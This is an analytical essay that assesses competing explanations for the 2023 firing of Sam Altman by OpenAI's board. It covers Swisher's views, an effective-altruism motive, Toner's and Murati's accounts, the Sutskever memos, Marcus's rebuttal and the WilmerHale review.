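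By March 2024, on stage with Altman, Swisher was calling the firing "just a power struggle", in which the people who held power on the board "had a certain point of view and had decided to take power". But in the same answer she said the split between "decelerationists" and "accelerationists", her labels for people who want AI development slowed or sped up, was "entirely true in terms of point of view".

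Swisher's example of a decelerationist was the person who had told her that humanity was doomed unless she helped stop Altman. She thought this was the plot of *The Terminator*. According to the City Arts & Lectures transcript, that person opposed Altman, but Swisher didn't say that the person spoke for the directors, so the remark is poor evidence of why they voted to fire him. She also criticized the accelerationists, and called a techno-optimist manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen "terrible".

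These explanations don't fit together well. If DevDay was the breaking point because Altman was commercialising too fast, then the conflict between speed and caution caused the firing, and the dichotomy wasn't false. The firing could be "just a power struggle" despite a real ideological split only if that split was the background to a fight over control. Some of the inconsistency is forgivable, since Swisher was relaying what sources told her on the first night and giving her own opinion by March. But her statements could be used to support almost any theory of the firing except the one the board gave.

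### The case for an EA motive

People inside the movement saw the connection at once, and a commenter in the EA Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* pointed out Toner's and McCauley's ties to EA. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* linked the firing to the earlier departure of Anthropic's founders, who were widely believed to have left because they thought OpenAI was taking too few safety precautions. On this reading, the directors were continuing an earlier argument about safety.

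The most specific evidence is *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. It is about costly signals, which are promises or actions that make the sender lose something if they turn out to be a bluff. A company that holds back a product for safety's sake sends such a signal because it gives up sales. The paper praised Anthropic for sending one by delaying Claude. Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper, which he thought was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

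The paper shows that Toner thought a rival had done better than OpenAI on one aspect of safety, but not that she wanted to fire Altman over it. Sutskever, whose vote the independent directors needed for a majority, disliked the paper. In the *ilya sutskever deposition transcript*, he calls it "a strange article" and says that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at least once supported the idea. It would be odd for an EA faction to depend on the vote of a man who had recently supported removing one of its two members.

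The merger talks with Anthropic also bear on the question, as does Toner's reported remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Toner has publicly disputed Sutskever's account of the talks. According to Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she "wasn't the one" who made the call with Anthropic happen, and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger.

Both episodes can be explained without effective altruism. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A director who took the charter literally could say what Toner said without any connection to effective altruism.

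The board's choice of Emmett Shear as chief executive is also ambiguous evidence. He had publicly argued two months earlier for slowing AI development, which fits a safety motive. But when he took the job, he said he wouldn't have taken it without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. The board's first choice had been Murati, who already ran the company's product work as well as its research.

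OpenAI's lawyers seem to have thought the theory worth pursuing. In Sutskever's deposition, one of them asked him step by step about the links between Toner, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of the first link. The questions established who knew whom, which was never really in dispute.

Effective altruism also mattered because it gave Altman's side a motive for removing directors linked to the movement. OpenAI's ties to it had been an embarrassment since the collapse of FTX. The Wall Street Journal reported that about two days before the firing, executives discussing Toner in a Slack channel that included Sutskever said that the real problem was effective altruism and that OpenAI needed to shed its associations with it. The directors may well have concluded that they would lose their majority if they waited. That would help explain the timing of the vote,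 but it would not show that EA beliefs made them want Altman gone.

### What the directors had heard

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board. Researchers were rumoured to have warned the directors about a secret project called Q*. Toner said instead that all four directors who fired Altman had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

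Her example of the board learning about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter is weaker than it now sounds, because OpenAI released the chatbot as a research preview and didn't expect it to take off. Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund is more serious. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from *The Optimist* (2025) by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, puts the fund at $175 million and says that OpenAI's investors would have seen none of its profits. Altman said he didn't benefit from it. Any board would want to know about such an arrangement, whatever its members thought about AI risk.

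Other complaints were about safety. Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. For example, according to Hagey's extract, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

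Toner said the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him" by the time Altman allegedly tried to push her off the board. If so, the quarrel over the paper can't have started the effort to remove him, though it probably hastened it.

Much of this relies on the account of Toner, who lost her board seat. Murati's evidence is harder to attribute to ideology or a grudge, because she worked to bring Altman back. In recorded testimony played at the Musk trial in May 2026, she said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The Verge Today reported Toner's testimony that the board's conversations with Murati had been "a significant factor" in its decision.

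Murati also described an incident that bears directly on safety, in which Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered, "no". Sutskever had put a similar allegation in his memo without checking it. Murati gave a first-hand account of what Altman told her, so the charge no longer depends on Sutskever's retelling.

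She distrusted how Altman ran the company, but she didn't want him gone. At a conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly after the firing, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of her remarks.

### The Sutskever memos

After Sutskever told the independent directors about his concerns, they asked him for the memos. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked him whether he had screenshots. This counts somewhat against the EA theory, since D'Angelo had no known connection with the movement.

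Sutskever opens his 52-page memo on Altman by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that he thought the appropriate action was "termination". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Only one of the sections that OpenAI's lawyer took him through was about a safety process, the disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo. The others were about management. One accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave him critical feedback. Another said he had told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. A third blamed him for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands, years earlier, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought those demands were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, which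 suggests he wasn't taking Anthropic's side.

People at OpenAI had similar complaints long before the memos. *Empire of AI* (2025), by the journalist Karen Hao, draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees. An article on the book, 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), reports that after OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, some members of Amodei's team thought Microsoft had received more access to the company's technology than Altman had led them to believe. That was two years before Toner joined the board. Amodei's team were also among the people at OpenAI most worried about safety, and he now runs a competitor, so they weren't neutral either. But their complaint was about candour, and it came too early to have been made up as an excuse for the 2023 vote.

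### Distrust and safety together

Concern about safety and distrust of Altman are compatible explanations for the firing. Toner said that the directors couldn't tell whether the safeguards worked because Altman had given them wrong information about safety reviews. McCauley testified that the directors had growing doubts about their oversight just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice reported.

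Sutskever made the same connection when he testified in May 2026 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Some of the directors who read the memos apparently made it too. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that they saw proof that a man whose role "entrusted him with the future of humanity" could not be trusted.

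Effective altruism could have made a difference here. Someone who believes AI might cause a catastrophe will tolerate less evasion from the person building it than someone who thinks of it as ordinary software. A board of investors might have heard everything Murati and Sutskever had to say and kept Altman anyway, because he was making them money. But OpenAI's stated mission set the same high standard for every director, and Sutskever and D'Angelo voted the same way as Toner and McCauley.

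Little the directors have said since the firing suggests that they would have objected to an honest chief executive with the same product plans. They presumably would have objected if they had mainly wanted to slow OpenAI down. Shear's denial that the firing was over a specific disagreement about safety also suggests that this was not their main aim, although he joined after the vote and struggled to get a full explanation himself.

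### Marcus's rebuttal and the WilmerHale review

Gary Marcus wrote after Toner's interview that every piece of evidence since the firing had supported his view and undermined Swisher's. In his account, she believed that Altman was "basically innocent" and that the directors had no legitimate reason to question his candour. Marcus argued that the directors meant exactly what they said when they called Altman "not consistently candid".

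At the time he was relying heavily on one participant's story, but the evidence is better now. Musk's lawyer, cross-examining Altman in 2026, named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying". The jury did not have to decide who was right, but it is hard to maintain that the directors had no legitimate reason to doubt Altman.

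Marcus goes too far when he calls this the "end of story". Swisher's main claim by then was that the firing was a power struggle, and evidence of dishonesty doesn't refute that. Altman had reportedly tried to remove Toner and reduced Sutskever's role at the company in October 2023. Sutskever had been waiting for a board on which Altman's friends lacked a majority. But Swisher's phrase "just a power struggle" is too narrow, because the fight over control of OpenAI was partly about whether Altman could be trusted with it.

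The best evidence on Altman's side is the WilmerHale review's finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary OpenAI published, the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That counts against both the EA theory and Swisher's first explanation. According to the same summary, however, the directors had acted within their discretion.

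No written report was published, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers assessed Murati's complaints or the memos. Altman has said that the lawyers briefed the new directors orally, but someone else involved has disputed his account. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, got their board seats through the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence but was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity. The phrase "a breakdown in trust" doesn't settle whether Altman lied, because trust can also break down when directors wrongly come to believe that a chief executive is lying.

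### Swisher's later views

In May 2025 Swisher interviewed Hagey and Hao together for her podcast. Both had spent years reporting on OpenAI, and their books described the directors' complaints in far more detail than anyone had in 2023. Hagey's account has since held up fairly well. In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed one claim in the Wall Street Journal article drawn from her book and corrected a detail in another. He hadn't spoken to her for the article.

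The description of On with Kara Swisher's *Sam Altman, OpenAI and the Future of Artificial (General) Intelligence* (2025) lists the firing among the episode's subjects, along with how Altman "used OpenAI's nonprofit status" to recruit researchers and bring in Musk. This is cooler toward Altman than Swisher had been on stage the year before, and her guests were two reporters whose work supports parts of the board's case. But she doesn't appear to have publicly withdrawn her claim that the firing was only a power struggle, or to have said that the directors had good reason to distrust Altman.
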